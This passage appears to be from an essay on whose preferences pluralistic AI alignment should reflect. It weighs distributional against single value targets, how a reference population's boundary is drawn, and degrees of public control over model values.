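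A distribution avoids the legitimacy problem of a single target only if the designer cannot choose the population, because leaving people out is the same as giving them a weight of zero. Suppose 60 people out of 100 support a policy. A designer who may count any 50 of them equally can produce any level of support from 20% to 100%. If the designer must include at least 90, the result can only fall between about 56% and 67%. An outside rule that leaves little room for exclusions limits the designer even if its boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

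Equal weights can also be justified without a vote. Gabriel discusses John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. In a population of *N* people, the average weight is 1/*N* under every scheme, because the weights add up to one. Someone behind the veil who cared only about average influence would therefore be indifferent between schemes. Someone who worried about ending up with the smallest weight would choose equal weights, which make the smallest weight as large as possible. In the example with India, the United States and Iceland, giving each country the same total weight leaves each person in India with only 41% of an equal share.

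That argument could persuade people who disagree about nearly everything else, but it has to start from a particular set of people behind the veil. It supports weighting those people equally but doesn't show who belongs in the set.

### Small disputes and single decisions

People often agree on most of a population and disagree about its edges, such as whether to include noncitizens or 16-year-olds. In such disputes, a distribution has a real advantage. If *w* and *v* are two sets of weights, the total variation distances satisfy

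$$TV\Big(\sum_i w_i p_i,\ \sum_i v_i p_i\Big) \le TV(w,v)$$

Moving 5% of the weight from some people to others can change at most 5% of the answers, because everyone else's contribution stays the same. In the city example, weighting by residents and weighting the districts equally are 0.27 apart, and the resulting targets are 0.17 apart.

A small change in the reference population can reverse a point target. Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer one answer and 49 prefer another. If two people who agree with the minority replace two from the majority, a model that always gives the most common answer switches to the other one, but the distribution moves by only two points. People therefore have more reason to tolerate an imperfect population boundary when the target is a distribution, because a small error in drawing it does little harm. This is the strongest support for the claim that a distribution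 eases the legitimacy problem.

The advantage has limits. When answers split 80 to 20, replacing two people would not change the most common answer, but it would still shift the distribution slightly. The bound is also weak when the rival populations barely overlap. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so the weights for an American public and a world public are about 0.96 apart. Switching from one to the other could change almost every answer.

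A distribution loses most of its advantage when the model has to act once. If a city asks an AI agent to choose its traffic plan for the next decade, the agent cannot carry out one plan 51% of the time and another 49%. If it adopts the more popular plan, replacing two people can again reverse the outcome. If it draws a plan at random, replacing two people changes each plan's chances by only two percentage points, but everyone then lives with whichever plan is drawn. A lottery can be fair, and people may accept one for places at a popular school, but they are less likely to accept one for a policy that half of them believe will cause deaths.

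*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that when preferences conflict and the system must combine them, preserving the distribution is not enough and a fair procedure is needed. It proposes choosing the option that maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Utility}_i(\sigma)$$

Suppose people rate their favourite of two traffic plans at 1 and the other at 0.2. With a split of 51 to 49, the product rule picks the more popular plan, so replacing two people can still reverse the decision. But if everyone rates a compromise at 0.7, the rule picks the compromise until 78 of the 100 people prefer the same plan. A good compromise therefore makes a single decision much less sensitive to who is counted. The rule finds that compromise from people's ratings of all the options, which a distribution of first choices doesn't record.

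### Publics that nobody chose

Defenders of democracy can reply that every real public began from an unchosen starting point. Many of today's borders came from wars, colonial rule and royal marriages, and early electorates often left out most adults. If such a start made every later decision illegitimate, no government would be legitimate, which hardly anyone believes. The regress argument therefore doesn't show that a distributional target can have no legitimacy at all.

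The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conservative solution to the boundary problem, which is to keep existing borders unless there is a pressing reason to change them, such as serious injustice. The borders may have arbitrary origins, but the people within them now depend on one another and have ways to hold power to account. Trying to redraw all the borders could also cause serious conflict, because no international body has the authority to settle the disputes.

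A developer can defend adopting an existing electorate more easily than assembling its own population. Citizens can vote a government out and challenge it in court, and these powers give an electorate much of its legitimacy even if its borders are arbitrary. People in a developer's survey usually have no such power over the developer. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes a similar complaint about training on aggregate preferences, which in practice are the preferences of whichever annotators the budget covered.

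The history of women's suffrage also suggests where the regress can stop. Women had a claim to vote for reasons such as living under the same laws as men. Those reasons were just as good before the men voted, so the claim did not depend on men's approval. A developer can defend its choice of population the same way, by giving reasons that people outside that population can assess.

Steingrüber and Baum raise a difficulty they call the *bootstrapping problem*. Even a basic requirement of democracy, such as free and equal votes, is a moral assumption that some of the people affected may reasonably reject. A procedure that has no justification cannot justify its results. They present this as a problem for democrats to address but do not consider it decisive. It applies just as much to a vote on a point target, so it gives no reason to prefer either kind of target.

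### Degrees of public control

If legitimacy comes in degrees, a developer can increase it without first solving the boundary problem. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe six levels of public control, inspired by the levels of automation used for self-driving cars. Their scale measures how much power an organisation has handed over to a democratic process, such as an assembly chosen by lot. Applied to the weights in a value target, it might look like this:

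| Level | How the weights are set |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer chooses alone. |
| 1 | An assembly makes recommendations, which the developer interprets as it likes. |
| 2 | The assembly writes exact weights, which apply unless the developer uses a preset procedure to amend or veto them. |
| 3 | The assembly's weights are binding. |
| 4 | A binding assembly meets automatically under preset conditions, such as before each major release. |
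| 5 | Public bodies that check one another also decide when and how to review the weights. |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can make a decision binding for a limited time, such as two years. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the scale with a poor process, because a binding decision by an uninformed or unrepresentative assembly could be worse than a recommendation. They therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can understand it.

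In their framework, Ovadya and colleagues treat the *constituent population*, from which the assembly is drawn, as an input to the process. The public gains control over the rules for such processes only at level 5, and even then someone has to set up the first process.

Current projects are near the bottom of the scale. Ovadya and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's consultation of Americans, as a process that informed development, which is level 1. OpenAI's collective alignment survey seems to be level 1 too, because staff decided which proposals to adopt.

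Switching to a distribution would not by itself make a project more legitimate. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) criticises Anthropic's exercise for selecting principles by majority vote although substantial minorities disagreed. A distribution would have kept the minorities' answers, but Anthropic would still have decided whom to ask and what to do with the results. A single target chosen by a binding public assembly could easily be more legitimate than a distribution whose weights a company picked in private.

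Regular revision also matters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) presents a training method whose reusable parts are meant to make it cheaper to update a model as people's values change. According to its ethical statement, the choice of jury, questions and voting rule determines whose values the model represents, and without public input the appearance of democracy could hide an unrepresentative result. Being able to update the weights therefore adds legitimacy only if people outside the company can start an update and affect its outcome.

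### Rules that survive their own vote

A developer could also ask whether a population would approve of its own boundary. Barberà and Jackson have studied a similar test for voting rules. They call a rule *self-stable* if no alternative would win enough votes to replace it in a vote held under the existing rule. They also consider constitutions with two rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the rules.

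Their test takes the voters as fixed, but it can be adapted to membership. In the town with 70 citizens and 30 noncitizens, a boundary passes if a majority of the people inside it vote to keep it. The result depends on who favours including noncitizens:

| Citizens in favour | Noncitizens in favour | Vote among citizens | Vote among all residents | Boundaries that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 60% exclude | 58% include | Both |
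| 42 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 60% include | 72% include | All residents |
| 28 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 60% exclude | 62% exclude | Citizens only |
| 36 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 51% include | 55% exclude | Neither |

The test works best in the second row, where even the people the narrower boundary favours reject it, as happened when men voted to enfranchise women. In the first row, both boundaries pass, so the test gives no basis for choosing between them. In the last row, each group votes to let the other decide.

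Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the boundary would make the last row stable, since neither vote reaches two thirds. But it would also preserve the citizens-only boundary in the second row, even though 60% of citizens want to abandon it. A boundary can therefore be stable merely because it is hard to change, which is a poor reason for the people it excludes to accept it.

Averaging residents' views would probably not settle the first row in a way that people on either side would accept. If 58% of residents want noncitizens to count fully and 42% want them not to count at all, each noncitizen would get 58% of a citizen's weight, but neither side thinks a noncitizen should count about half as much as a citizen. Self-stability is more useful for ruling out populations than for finding the right one.

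### The dispute over current projects

*Value pluralism and AI value alignment* is more critical of existing attempts, which it examines using a framework called COMAL (criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy). It argues that the space of possible pluralistic values is vastly larger than researchers usually recognise, and that recent pluralistic projects remain "theoretically fragile and democratically suspect".

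The claim about the number of possible targets is plausible, since four definitions of the American public, three wordings of a question and two ways of handling "don't know" already give 24. But many different targets can still give similar answers. In the 25-country data, the same change of weights moved the target by 22 points on drinking but only about 3 on extramarital affairs.

The doubt about democratic standing is stronger, since companies still control whom they ask and whether to follow the answers. But this doubt concerns who holds power, and it would apply to most single targets too. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* also sketches metrics for how broad and deep a system's pluralism is. These could help identify a project that consults a narrow group, but a high score for breadth would not show that the developer had the right to choose the group.

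Part of the disagreement is about what legitimacy requires. If every choice must be approved by a public that an earlier legitimate choice defined, no target can be legitimate, and neither can any state. If legitimacy comes in degrees, evidence can help, such as a sensitivity analysis like the one described earlier, which would show where the choice of population and weights matters. Where different choices give similar results, people whose preferred weights are rejected lose little. Where the results differ widely, the developer could ask the people who would lose weight under each rule whether they find the reasons for that rule acceptable.

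An experiment could compare the two kinds of target by training one model to give the majority's answer and another to match the distribution, using the same population and weights. Researchers would explain both to people who hold minority views, give them a real option to use a different model, and ask which arrangement they could accept. The researchers would also vary whether a company or a binding assembly had chosen the population. If people with minority views accepted the distribution more often regardless of who had chosen the population, that would support the distribution's defenders. If only the chooser affected acceptance, that would support Baum's view that the choice between following society's views and following a preset ethical view matters less than the decisions behind it.

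Such an experiment would measure whether people accept a rule, not whether they have reason to. People may accept an unfair rule because they haven't heard the objections to it, or reject a fair one because it reduces their influence. The researchers would therefore need to present the best arguments on each side before asking participants for their view, and to include people whom every proposed population leaves out.
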